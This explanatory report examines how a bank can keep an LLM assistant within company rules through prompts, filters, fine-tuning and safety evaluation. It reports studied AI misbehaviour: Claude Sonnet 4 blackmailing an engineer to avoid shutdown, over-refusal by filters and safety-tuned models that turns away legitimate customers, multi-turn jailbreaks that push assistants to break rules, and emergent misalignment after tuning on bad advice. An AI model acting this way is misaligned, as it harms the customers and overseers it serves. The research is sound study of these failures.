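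Choi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Their *Compass* benchmark has 5,920 requests for eight invented organisations, including FinSecure, the bank. Some requests are plainly allowed or forbidden, while the borderline ones are written to look forbidden when they are allowed, or the reverse. In one borderline request to the healthcare provider, someone's colleague has collapsed with chest pain. The request sounds like one for a diagnosis, but the person wants the cardiac unit's number and the right entrance for the ambulance, which the assistant may give.

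With the rules in the prompt, seven models handled between 97.5% and 99.8% of plain allowed requests correctly, but only 13% to 40% of plain forbidden ones. The team then tried stronger wording, a few worked examples in the prompt, and an input filter. The table gives the percentage of requests that two of the models handled correctly:

| | Plain allowed | Borderline allowed | Plain forbidden | Borderline forbidden |
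|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Claude Sonnet 4**, rules in prompt | 98.0 | 92.8 | 22.1 | 20.5 |
| Stronger wording | 99.0 | 92.3 | 23.1 | 19.8 |
| Worked examples | 98.1 | 87.2 | 28.0 | 33.9 |
| Input filter | 93.3 | 36.9 | 96.5 | 60.6 |
| **GPT-5**, rules in prompt | 99.8 | 96.6 | 13.0 | 3.3 |
| Stronger wording | 99.4 | 96.4 | 12.2 | 3.9 |
| Worked examples | 100.0 | 97.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 |
| Input filter | 94.7 | 37.2 | 96.7 | 54.2 |

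The stronger wording, which told the assistant to refuse prohibited topics immediately, barely helped, and the score on plain forbidden requests fell slightly for four of the five models tested. Worked examples added five to seven points for four of the five. Supplying retrieved documents didn't help with borderline forbidden requests, where the average score fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. Documents can give an assistant facts such as the notice period without teaching it to avoid forbidden topics such as index funds.

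How can models break rules in under 4% of answers on one test and fail 60% to 87% of the time on the other? Most of the gap comes from the scoring. Varshney and colleagues counted answers that broke a rule. Choi and colleagues required the assistant to refuse explicitly, so an answer that broke no rule still failed if it didn't also contain a refusal. Their own breakdown of the answers to plain forbidden requests shows how much this matters:

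| Answer to a plain forbidden request | Share | Score |
|---|---:|---|
| Refused, broke no rule | 25.8% | Pass |
| Didn't refuse, broke no rule | 63.1% | Fail |
| Broke a rule | 11.1% | Fail |

So about 85% of the failures were answers that the judge model rated as compliant. Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant which fund to buy, and it replies with the interest rate on the savings account and the number of the advice line. The bank might be happy with that answer, but it would count as a failure. The stronger prompt for the car maker allowed the assistant to respond to questions about competitors by describing the company's own cars, but an answer that did only that would also have counted as a failure.

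Choi and colleagues instead think the answers in the 63% show that the model didn't recognise the request as forbidden. That may often be true, and a bank could reasonably want an explicit refusal so that customers don't mistake a general answer for advice. But failing to refuse is much less serious than recommending that a customer buy a fund, and the headline figure combines the two.

The 11% is also uncertain. The judge saw the rules and the assistant's answer but not the customer's question, so it could miss an answer like the one about index funds charging lower fees, which breaks the bank's rule only because of what the customer asked. For borderline forbidden requests, the judge found that 25% of the answers broke a rule and another 66% broke none but failed to refuse. A separate analysis contradicts this by sorting all the failed answers into three types of violation, so the actual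 rate of rule-breaking on these requests could be well above 25%.

Differences in rules, models and judges probably explain some of the remaining gap between 11% and the figures from Varshney and colleagues. Choi and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to imitate a fast commercial assistant.

A third test supports the idea that these models can refuse when the case is clear. In *OFFTOPICEVAL*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) gave models narrow jobs, such as booking medical appointments, and then asked them unrelated exam questions. GPT-5 refused 98% of these, but only 13% of the plain forbidden requests in *Compass*. An exam question has nothing to do with booking appointments, so refusing is the only useful reply. Most of the forbidden requests in *Compass* are close to the company's business, so a model can easily offer something helpful and harmless instead.

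Lei and colleagues also found that the position of an instruction can matter. They added a short reminder after the user's message, telling the model to go back to its system prompt. On unrelated questions disguised as part of the job, refusals by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 rose from 4% to 85%, while its acceptance of legitimate questions hardly changed (99.6% to 98.3%). For GPT-5, refusals rose from 63% to 73%. But the same reminder made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, refuse 43% of legitimate questions, up from 3%. The reminder is easy to try, but the bank has to test it on allowed requests before using it.

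### When several rules apply at once

The question about notice periods and index funds involves two rules, as real customers' questions often do. In the sample of real conversations Liu and colleagues examined, requests involving several rules were about three times as likely to go wrong as those involving one.

Researchers wrote 900 requests that each involved several company rules, covering 30 invented companies, and tested nine models with the rules in the system prompt. They also split the requests into single-rule versions and gave those to five of the models. Error rates were 2% to 4% on the single-rule versions and 16% to 49% on the combined ones. GPT-5.5 had the lowest error rate on the combined requests at 15.9%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 18.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 27.0% wrong and DeepSeek-V3.2 got 49.3% wrong. Longer requests were no harder than shorter ones, so the combination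 of rules seems to be the problem.

Models usually got one side right and missed the other. Seven of the nine models struggled most with requests that required the assistant to take a step before answering. For example, if the bank required it to ask whether a loan was for a business before quoting terms, the typical mistake would be to quote the terms immediately.

The average error rate was 33.1%, or about 44% after correcting for the judge's misses and false alarms. (The single-rule rates are below the judge's false-alarm rate of about 5%, so they could be mostly false alarms.) But Liu and colleagues designed the requests to be difficult. In a smaller comparison, only 4% of the answers were wrong when a language model simply wrote the requests from the company's rules, against 32% with their full method. Customers who ask about two things at once should therefore get a wrong answer less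 than a third of the time.

The team also tested the method on three public chatbots, run by the cities of Tampa, Denver and Seabrook. They wrote 30 requests for each and found errors in 44 of the 90 answers (48.9%). The requests were again deliberately hard, and the researchers worked from published rules, so the figure is not an estimate of how often residents get bad answers.

Liu and colleagues' results are the most current of the group, with models mostly from the spring of 2026. *Compass*, by Choi and colleagues, was published at a conference in July 2026, but the newest model in its main comparison, GPT-5, dates from August 2025. Varshney and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4o. A bank choosing a model now will probably pick a newer one than any of these, and it may well do better. The bank can test this with a few hundred combined requests of its own, each with a handling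 contract.

### Users who keep trying

Almost any test with single requests understates what a determined user can do. Varshney and colleagues used a team of language models to plan conversations that pushed an assistant to break a particular rule, adapting to its replies over up to seven turns. These conversations got GPT-4o to break 25% of the rules, Llama 3.3 to break 38% and the much smaller Qwen3-8B to break 84%. Length alone wasn't the cause. When a few ordinary questions preceded a forbidden one, all but one small model broke the rules about as rarely as in single exchanges.

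In these figures, a rule counts as broken if any one of five planned conversations succeeded in breaking it. If each conversation had the same independent chance of success, a 5.6% chance would be enough to produce GPT-4o's 25% (1 − 0.944⁵ ≈ 0.25), and a 31% chance would be enough to produce Qwen3-8B's figure. The judge may have been too strict. Two people checked 26 of GPT-4o's answers and agreed with each other considerably more than with the judge, and some of the supposed violations had little to do with the rule.

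After an assistant breaks a rule once, it can be more likely to do so again. Lei and colleagues retested models right after they had answered a disguised off-topic question. Llama 3.3, acting as an HR assistant, normally refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions, but it refused only 53% after answering a disguised one. The bank's software should therefore remove any rule-breaking exchange from the conversation before the assistant sees the next message, or end the conversation and offer to connect the user with a member of staff.

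How much this matters depends on the rule. A user who coaxes the assistant into naming a competitor does the bank little harm, though a screenshot could embarrass it. A false promise that a loan will be approved is more serious, because the customer may try to hold the bank to it. Hoover and colleagues cite the case of Air Canada, which was held responsible for refunds its chatbot had mistakenly offered.

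### What an input filter costs

In *Compass*, the input filter was the only measure that greatly increased refusals. The filter was GPT-4.1 Nano, a small, cheap OpenAI model. It raised correct handling of plain forbidden requests to about 97% for every model, and of borderline forbidden requests to between 54% and 61%. (The paper's text gives a figure above 96% for borderline forbidden requests too, but its results tables, including one for the filter alone, show the lower figures.) Correct handling of borderline allowed requests fell to between 35% and 38%.

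The filter on its own blocked 61% of the borderline allowed requests and 54% of the borderline forbidden ones, so it did slightly worse than a coin toss at telling them apart. It evidently relied on surface features, and these requests were written to make those features misleading. Blocking allowed requests harms customers with legitimate needs, such as someone trying to get an ambulance to the right entrance.

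Choi and colleagues compared three models as filters, and their results let the bank estimate the trade-off. Suppose that its 10,000 daily questions consist of 9,400 plain allowed requests, 300 borderline allowed ones, 250 plain forbidden ones and 50 borderline forbidden ones. Suppose also that the assistant alone would break a rule in 11% of its answers to plain forbidden requests and 25% of its answers to borderline ones, as in *Compass*. That makes about 40 violations a day. If each filter blocks requests at its average rate across the eight organisations, and is as likely to block a request that would lead to a violation as any other forbidden request, the results are:

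| Filter | Violations stopped | Violations left | Allowed requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 28 | 12 | 480 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 33 | 7 | 660 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38 | 2 | 265 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash would be the best of the three filters for the bank on both counts, although it looks the harshest on the benchmark, where it blocked 72% of borderline allowed requests. It blocked only 0.5% of plain allowed requests, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1 Nano, and the bank receives far more of those than of any other kind. The bank should therefore compare filters first by how often they block ordinary questions about fees and opening hours. It needs a large sample to measure that rate. GPT-4.1 Nano blocked 6 of the 35 plain allowed requests at FinSecure, and if that rate held at the bank, the filter would turn away about 1,800 legitimate customers a day instead of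 660.

Even the best filter in the table blocks about seven legitimate requests for each violation it stops. It is worth using only if a violation does more than seven times as much harm as wrongly refusing a customer. The bank would probably accept this trade-off for investment advice, but not for mentions of competitors, so it should use the filter only for its few most serious rules and leave the others to the system prompt.

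The bank could also send blocked requests to a slower model that reasons about the rules, as OpenAI does. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the filter, about 556 requests a day would be blocked, of which 265 are legitimate. If the slower model released 80% of the legitimate requests and kept back 90% of the forbidden ones, 53 customers would be wrongly refused and about 34 violations stopped. Only one customer in eighteen would have to wait for the second check. The two models may make the same mistakes, though, so the bank should test the second one on requests that the first has blocked.

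### Checking the answer instead

An input filter runs before the assistant answers, so it can't check whether the answer breaks a rule. In the example above, the assistant would break a rule on only 40 of the 300 forbidden requests. A check on the finished answer can let the other 260 through. It also works better for combined requests, because it can flag the sentence about index funds and keep the one about the notice period. Filters such as gpt-oss-safeguard and DynaGuard can check answers as well as requests.

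The check should cover the whole exchange, including the customer's question, because some answers break a rule only in context. A refusal also shouldn't count as proof of compliance. In an example from Choi and colleagues, GPT-5 told a patient that it couldn't give medical advice and then explained what a higher dose of blood-pressure medicine would do.

Another check compares the answer with the retrieved documents. Ordinary software can check the numbers by extracting every rate, fee and notice period from the draft and looking for them in the passages the assistant received. This would catch a fee of 2.5% where the schedule lists 2.75%, but it would miss an invented fee waiver, which contains no number. To catch that, the bank needs a model that splits the answer into claims and checks whether the passages support each one, much as Vectara's detector does for summaries.

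The accuracy such a check needs depends on what happens to the answers it flags. In the earlier example, the assistant had the right passage but failed to answer correctly 450 times a day, and answered correctly 8,550 times. Suppose all 450 failed answers contained an unsupported claim, and the check caught 80% of them but also flagged 5% of the correct answers. It would flag 360 bad answers and 428 good ones. If the software withheld every flagged answer, more than half of the affected customers would lose a correct reply. If it instead returned the draft to the assistant with an explanation of the problem, most of those 428 customers would only wait a little longer. Hoover and colleagues designed DynaGuard's explanations for this kind of correction.

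Both checks will pass an answer that faithfully quotes the wrong passage. The checks also take time, and the customer can't see the answer appear word by word until they finish. Most bank customers would probably not mind waiting around a second per check, but they would mind a reasoning model that takes eight seconds.

### Handing the customer to a person

A rewrite can fail too, and some rules require a person from the start, so staff time limits how many requests the bank can hand over. If staff spent five minutes on each of the 556 blocked requests, they would need about 46 hours a day, the work of six full-time employees. Using the slower model as a second check would leave about 314 requests, or 26 hours of work. Most of these would be forbidden requests, such as demands for a share tip, which the assistant can decline itself in a sentence. The bank can reserve its staff for fraud,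 complaints and cases where the checks disagree.

When a rule or check requires a transfer to staff, the software should make it automatically. An assistant may write "I'll pass you to a colleague" without doing so, and a customer reporting a stolen card could be left waiting in an empty chat. The software should also send staff the conversation and the reason for the transfer, so the customer doesn't have to repeat everything. If staff record whether each transfer was necessary, the bank steadily collects real requests that its filter wrongly blocked, which an invented benchmark can't provide.

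## Training company rules into the model

Prompts and filters don't change the model's weights, so the bank has to send its rules with every request. The bank could instead train the model to follow the rules without having them in the prompt. Researchers have tried this with example answers, preference pairs, rewards calculated from a checklist, and training in how to reason about the rules.

### Example answers written with the rules in view

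Context distillation uses a prompt to produce training data. Staff give a model the bank's full rules and ask it how much notice a customer must give to withdraw £20,000, and whether the money would do better in an index fund. They keep the answer if it states the thirty-day notice period and declines to compare the account with the fund. Then they delete the rules from the example and train the model on the question and answer with the ordinary SFT loss. After thousands of such examples, the model should answer as if the rules were still in its prompt.

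*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the deleted instructions contribute. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the paper's tests for serious misconduct, such as blackmailing an engineer at a fictional company to avoid being shut down. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the model had behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%. The researchers then generated the answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training, which reduced the rate to about 3%. Both sets of answers showed good behaviour, but those written with the instructions were more likely to give reasons for it. The bank's examples could likewise explain why the assistant can't compare a fund with a savings account, instead of just changing the subject.

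Company rules may be harder to absorb than general good conduct because they contain exact conditions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, a study from Amazon and the University of Illinois, generated artificial sets of rules and varied how deeply they nested one condition inside another. A nested rule at the bank might send a disputed card payment to one team if the customer still has the card and to another if she doesn't. Each SFT example contained a request, a worked chain of reasoning and the correct actions, with a short identifier in place of the rules. These are the shares of tasks that Qwen3-32B completed:

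| Depth of conditions | Rules in prompt | SFT, 1,000 examples | SFT, 30,000 examples | Extra training, then SFT on 30,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 82% | 3% | 78% | 80% |
| 2 | 62% | 2% | 42% | 57% |
| 3 | 53% | 1% | 36% | 47% |

For the extra training in the last column, a language model sorted the rules into facts, behaviour and conditions, then wrote paraphrases, questions with answers, and simulated cases. The team trained on this text as in pretraining. This helped most when examples were scarce. With 1,000 examples and the deepest conditions, success rose from 1% to 16%. But no trained version of Qwen3-32B did as well as the original model with the rules in its prompt.

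Training did far more for the older Qwen2.5-32B. It completed 1% of the hardest tasks with the rules in its prompt and 85% after the full training. On this evidence, training rules into a model mainly helps models that are bad at following rules in a prompt, and the bank has little reason to choose such a model.

The team also used τ-bench, a benchmark from the same family as 𝜏³-Banking, in which a model handles customers' requests for an invented airline or shop under written rules. They simplified it by giving the model each request in full instead of through a conversation. Qwen3-32B wrote its own training answers, and the team kept the 282 that succeeded. With the rules in the prompt, the model completed 27.0% of the tasks. It completed 23.5% after SFT and 28.7% after the full training, which also made the input about a third shorter. These percentages match 31, 27 and 33 successes in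 115 tasks, so the full training gained two tasks in a single run. This is reasonable evidence that a company can shorten its prompt without losing much performance, but very weak evidence that training improves how well the model follows the rules.

Rhodes and Singer describe newer tests for agents, including JourneyBench, which checks whether customer-support agents follow step-by-step operating procedures, and MAC-Bench, which tests whether teams of agents follow 847 rules taken from regulations while someone tries to manipulate the agents. Both tests score compliance and task completion together, so the bank would need to look at individual failures to see whether an agent broke a rule or was unable to complete the task.

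### Rewards for compliance

SFT shows the model only good answers, while a preference pair also shows it an answer to avoid. For the customer with £20,000, the bank can use the same good answer as the preferred one, but it needs to pair it with two kinds of rejected answer, some that recommend the fund and some that refuse the whole request. It can then train the model on these pairs with RLHF or DPO, as it would on any other preferences.

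A model can learn to refuse harmless requests if its training data has too few examples that mark such refusals as wrong. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happened at OpenAI. Annotators who knew the safety rules well rated four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts on a scale from 1 to 7. The first model trained on these ratings refused every allowed request in the test set. Too few refusals of harmless requests had received low ratings, so the reward model hadn't learned that a refusal could be wrong. The team had to repair the data and train again.

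As an alternative, they proposed rule-based rewards, which replace most of the human ratings with a checklist. The team broke the rules into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for answer *y* to prompt *x* is

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) + Σ *wᵢ* *φᵢ*(*x*, *y*)

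where *r* is an ordinary reward model's score for helpfulness, each *φᵢ* is the probability of a statement or a combination of statements, and *wᵢ* is its weight. To set the weights, the team used the rules to generate better and worse answers to the same prompts, then minimised

*L* = max(0, 1 + *R*(worse) − *R*(better))

This loss reaches zero once the better answer leads by at least one point.

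Suppose the bank's reward model gives 2.0 to an answer that recommends the index fund and 1.2 to the compliant one. The checking model estimates the probability of "recommends an investment" at 90% for the first answer and 10% for the second. If that statement has a weight of zero, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 1.2, or 1.8. With a weight of −2.5, the scores become −0.25 and 0.95, and the loss is zero. The compliant answer now scores higher, so reinforcement learning will favour it.

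The team labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the checking model's prompts, and fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. Researchers who didn't know which model had written each answer then marked the results:

| Training | Answers without forbidden content | Allowed requests not refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% |
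| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The model trained on human ratings was the safest, but it refused about 15% of allowed requests, five times as many as the model trained with the checklist. The checklist model's balance between safety and refusals would clearly be better for the bank's competitor rule, but the bank might accept the extra refusals for investment advice.

The experiment covered erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, so it doesn't show how well a checklist would work for company rules. The checking model also has to be accurate. OpenAI's largest model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, but a much smaller one was right only 68% of the time. A bank could try the approach by writing similar checks as graders for a reinforcement fine-tuning service, such as the one Microsoft recommends for business rules.

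### Reasoning from the written rules

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and training can shape those steps too. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to do this in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024). A model answers prompts that include the relevant safety rules and reasons about which ones apply. A judge model that also has the rules discards the poor examples. The team then removes the rules from the prompts and runs SFT on both the reasoning and the answers, so that the model learns to recall the rules and apply them. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, a judge model scores the final answers against the rules.

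OpenAI used the method for its o-series reasoning models and reported that the models became harder to manipulate and refused fewer legitimate requests. Some unsafe behaviour remains after the training, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes it to the base model.

In principle, this suits requests that involve several rules. For the £20,000 question, the model could recall in its reasoning that it may give published terms but may not recommend investments, then deal with each half separately. But Liu, Wang and colleagues point out that deliberative alignment has concentrated on general safety and neglected the step-by-step procedures found in business rules. In their own experiment, the model still struggled with nested conditions even though the examples included worked reasoning. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard filters, which developed from this approach,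 may be more useful to a bank because they reason about whatever rules the prompt contains.

### Whether the training generalises

Training is useful to the bank only if it also works on questions outside the examples. Choi and colleagues tested this across industries. They collected 4,121 answers that had passed their *Compass* tests for seven of the eight invented organisations, and used them to train LoRA matrices for two small models. They then tested the models on the eighth organisation, a telecom company. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model handled correctly:

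| | Plain allowed | Borderline allowed | Plain forbidden | Borderline forbidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, prompt only | 96.7 | 85.7 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| After training | 96.7 | 89.5 | 71.7 | 60.5 |
| **Gemma 3 4B**, prompt only | 100.0 | 87.6 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| After training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 60.0 | 62.2 |

The training contained no telecom examples, so the models must have learned something more general than the seven lists of rules. They also got better at handling requests that were borderline but allowed, most of which the input filter had blocked.

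This also made Gemma worse at ordinary questions, where it handled 26 of 30 correctly, down from all 30. With so few questions, its true failure rate could be between about 4% and 31%. At the observed 13%, the bank would mishandle about 1,250 of its 9,400 plain allowed requests a day, far more than the number of forbidden requests it receives.

The gain on forbidden requests may also partly reflect the form of the answers. Every training answer to a forbidden request contained the explicit refusal that *Compass* requires, so the models may mainly have learned to refuse openly where they previously gave a harmless general answer. Choi and colleagues don't report how often the models broke a rule before and after training. They also generated the requests for all eight organisations in the same way, using the same six methods to disguise forbidden ones, so the models had already seen these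 methods in training when they were tested on a new industry.

Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on scenarios similar to a test can improve its test score without improving its behavior much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never used blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

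A dataset less similar to the test worked better. In it, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the model gave careful advice. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model as much as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios had, and the model did better on a broader audit. The result depended on the quality of the answers. A model had rewritten each one to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, and when the team skipped that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%. This suggests that the bank's staff should work on a few hundred well-explained answers to varied questions before the bank produces thousands that resemble its test.

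Training models on documents that describe good behaviour has had mixed results. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on text about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In related runs, the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, however, a model trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on documents about misaligned AI. The two teams used different models, documents and later training, any of which could explain the difference. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes of Anthropic's own work that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

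Published specifications offer another way to check whether a laboratory has trained its rules into its models. Rhodes and Singer tested models on both OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. The constitution is apparently easier to satisfy, since three models from other companies scored an average of 9.6 points higher on it than on the Model Spec. Two Claude models scored 13.4 and 12.1 points higher on it. After adjusting for the 9.6-point average, the Claude models have an advantage of 3.8 and 2.5 points on their own maker's document, and GPT-4o has a disadvantage of 2.7 points on its own maker's. None of these adjusted differences is distinguishable from zero.

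GPT-4o came out sixteen months before the version of the Model Spec used in the test, so it couldn't have learned that text. GPT-5.5 came out four months after it. On the same tests, GPT-4o violated 41.5% of the Model Spec's hard constraints, GPT-5.5 violated 31.7%, and the two Claude models violated 22.0% and 23.2%. These results don't show how much training on the Model Spec helped, because nobody tested GPT-5.5 without that training. But the Claude models followed OpenAI's rules better than OpenAI's own models did, so general skill at following rules probably matters more than whose rules they are.

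The bank can test whether the tuned model generalises by leaving one rule and one style of question out of the training examples. If the model improves only on the rules and styles in those examples, the bank should expect little improvement with customers who ask in other ways.

### Rules in the prompt or in the weights

Suppose a bank's compliance department relaxes the ban on discussing competitors so that the assistant can explain how to move an account from another bank. If the rules are in the prompt, someone can make this change by adding a sentence. The bank might hope that the same sentence in the prompt would also override rules trained into the weights.

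Liu, Wang and colleagues tested such overrides on Qwen3-32B after training it on 30,000 examples with the deepest conditions. When a new instruction changed part of the rules, the original model, working from its prompt, completed 53% of the tasks, while the fully trained model completed 25% and the SFT model none. When the prompt replaced the rules entirely, the fully trained model completed 5% and the SFT model again completed none. Both trained models did about as well as the original on a general test of instruction following, so the bank wouldn't have found the problem with a standard benchmark.

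Rules in the weights are as hard to audit as facts stored there, and asking the model about them is a poor substitute for a dated copy of the prompt. When the Amazon and Illinois team asked their fully trained model about its rules, its answers scored 59 out of 100 after 1,000 SFT examples but only 13 after 30,000, even though the model had got better at the tasks. The original model, with the rules in its prompt, scored 76.

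Prompts aren't always reliable either. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, estimated how much weight two organisations gave to different factors in past decisions, then described those weights in the prompt. They scored how closely each model's weights matched the organisation's, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). In human rights cases, the description raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from about −0.06 to 0.63. In consumer credit decisions, none of the five models scored above 0.21, partly because they resisted giving more weight to attributes such as sex and foreign-worker status. That resistance is desirable for a bank today, but a company still can't assume that a model will adopt a decision policy just because the prompt describes it.

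The cost of changing the competitor rule depends mainly on how much data the bank has to replace. Suppose staff need ten minutes to write an example and five to check an answer or compare two. Wording and testing the change takes 10 hours under every method. Retraining adds 20 hours, because staff have to examine the assistant's behaviour on all the other rules more thoroughly:

| Where the rules are | Extra work on the data | Total staff time |
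|---|---|---:|
| In the prompt | None | 10 hours |
| Trained in with SFT | Check 200 old examples, write 300 new ones | 97 hours |
| Trained in with preference pairs | Check 200 old pairs, compare 300 new ones | 72 hours |
| Trained in with a checklist reward | Label 60 answers to test the revised statements | 35 hours |
| Trained in with deliberative alignment | Check 120 examples generated from the new text | 40 hours |

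The numbers of examples are guesses, but the ranking is likely to hold. The checklist and deliberative alignment keep the rules as text that software can use to produce new training signals, while SFT examples and preference pairs embed the old rule in hundreds of answers. If staff generated the SFT answers with context distillation instead of writing them by hand, the work needed to update them would be closer to that of deliberative alignment. All four trained versions also need a new training run, so the change would probably take days or weeks to reach customers, and the bank would need to put the new rule in the prompt until then.

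Training does save tokens, however. At an assumed price of £1 per million, the 25 million tokens saved each day in the earlier example are worth about £9,100 a year, or less if repeated text is discounted. Changing one rule takes 87 hours longer in the SFT version than in the prompt. At £50 an hour, that adds £4,350 per change, so two changes a year would use up nearly all the saving.

Some companies have far more rules. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that real business prompts can already contain about 50,000 tokens of rules, which would cost about £180,000 a year to send at 10,000 requests a day and the same price. Such a company could first try retrieving only the rules relevant to each request, which keeps them readable and easy to change. It might then train the model on the stable rules, such as the order of steps in an identity check, and leave those that change often in the prompt.

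If the bank does want to train for compliance, it should keep the rules in its training prompts and vary them. Some prompts would forbid any mention of competitors and others would allow help with moving an account, so the model could get both right only by reading the rules. Li and colleagues trained their filter on changing lists of rules for the same reason. Keeping the rules in the prompt uses more tokens than training them into the model, but the compliance department can still change a rule by editing a sentence.

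## How tuning can weaken the safety training already present

The laboratory's safety training makes the model refuse to help with fraud, weapons or self-harm, but it depends on the same weights that the bank's training changes. The bank's 5,000 examples about fees and handovers contain hardly any harmful requests, so the training loss won't rise if the model becomes more willing to help with such requests.

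### Why harmless examples can reduce refusals

*Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) gives two explanations from earlier research. One is that the model forgets its safety behaviour as it learns something new, much as it can forget facts. The other is that safety training is often shallow, mainly affecting the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually continues as it began, refusing after "I can't help" and helping after "Here are".

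Suppose the untuned model begins with a refusal 99% of the time when someone asks for help with fraud, while nearly all the bank's training examples begin with direct help. If training on them made a helpful opening 20 times more likely relative to a refusal for every request, the odds of a refusal would fall from 99:1 to about 5:1, and the model would help with about one fraud request in six. Tests on fees and opening hours would show no change, because the model was already answering those questions.

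Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave the first well-known demonstration. They tuned two models for one epoch on Alpaca and on Dolly, another public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5. These are the shares of replies with the worst score:

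| Model and training data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fraud and economic harm, both particular concerns for a bank, were among the categories where safety consistently weakened most. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally weakened it further. The form of the training examples may matter more than their content. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites a study in which harmless examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage.

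Later results on professional data are milder and less consistent. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, tuned three small models on healthcare, legal and finance data and gave them 200 harmful requests. Among the models with safety training, ordinary tuning increased the share of requests answered by an average of 3.3 percentage points, or about seven requests. The largest rise was 10.3 points, in Google's Gemma 2 2B after healthcare training. Gemma also lost about 6 points on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, after healthcare and finance training, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after legal and finance training. Results for larger medical models also vary. According to *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical tuning made UltraMedical safer but Meditron3,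 OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe.

The most reassuring evidence comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They tuned eight open-weight models on deliberately flawed answers and, as a control, on good answers to the same prompts. The good answers caused almost no increase in misbehaviour, perhaps partly because the team trained for one epoch at a twentieth of Paramkusham's learning rate. On this evidence, a bank that trains this lightly on good answers should expect little or no loss of safety, but it can't assume that without testing.

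### When flawed examples spread to other behaviour

Training on bad answers can do much more damage. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the team called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the often-quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adds that the effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes.

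Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions on each of several subjects, including health, law and personal finance, with both correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers for any one subject made it misbehave on unrelated questions, but training on the correct answers didn't. When asked for ways to make quick money, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly incorrect answers caused slightly more misbehavior than absurd ones.

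Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active after training on bad advice. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the tuned models. They suggest that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, and that the easiest way to fit thousands of bad answers is to imitate a character who would give them. This would explain why training on insecure code written for a class did no harm, since a helpful teacher might well write such code.

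Reinforcement learning can have the same result. OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned when the team trained it with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. A bank's grader would have to be badly wrong to resemble that one, but the finding is another reason to check which answers a grader accepts.

How often the effect appears depends heavily on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code consistently affected only two of twelve open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, while reckless medical advice affected all twelve. They concluded that larger models are more vulnerable. However, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small model, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on bad advice about cars, careers or education.

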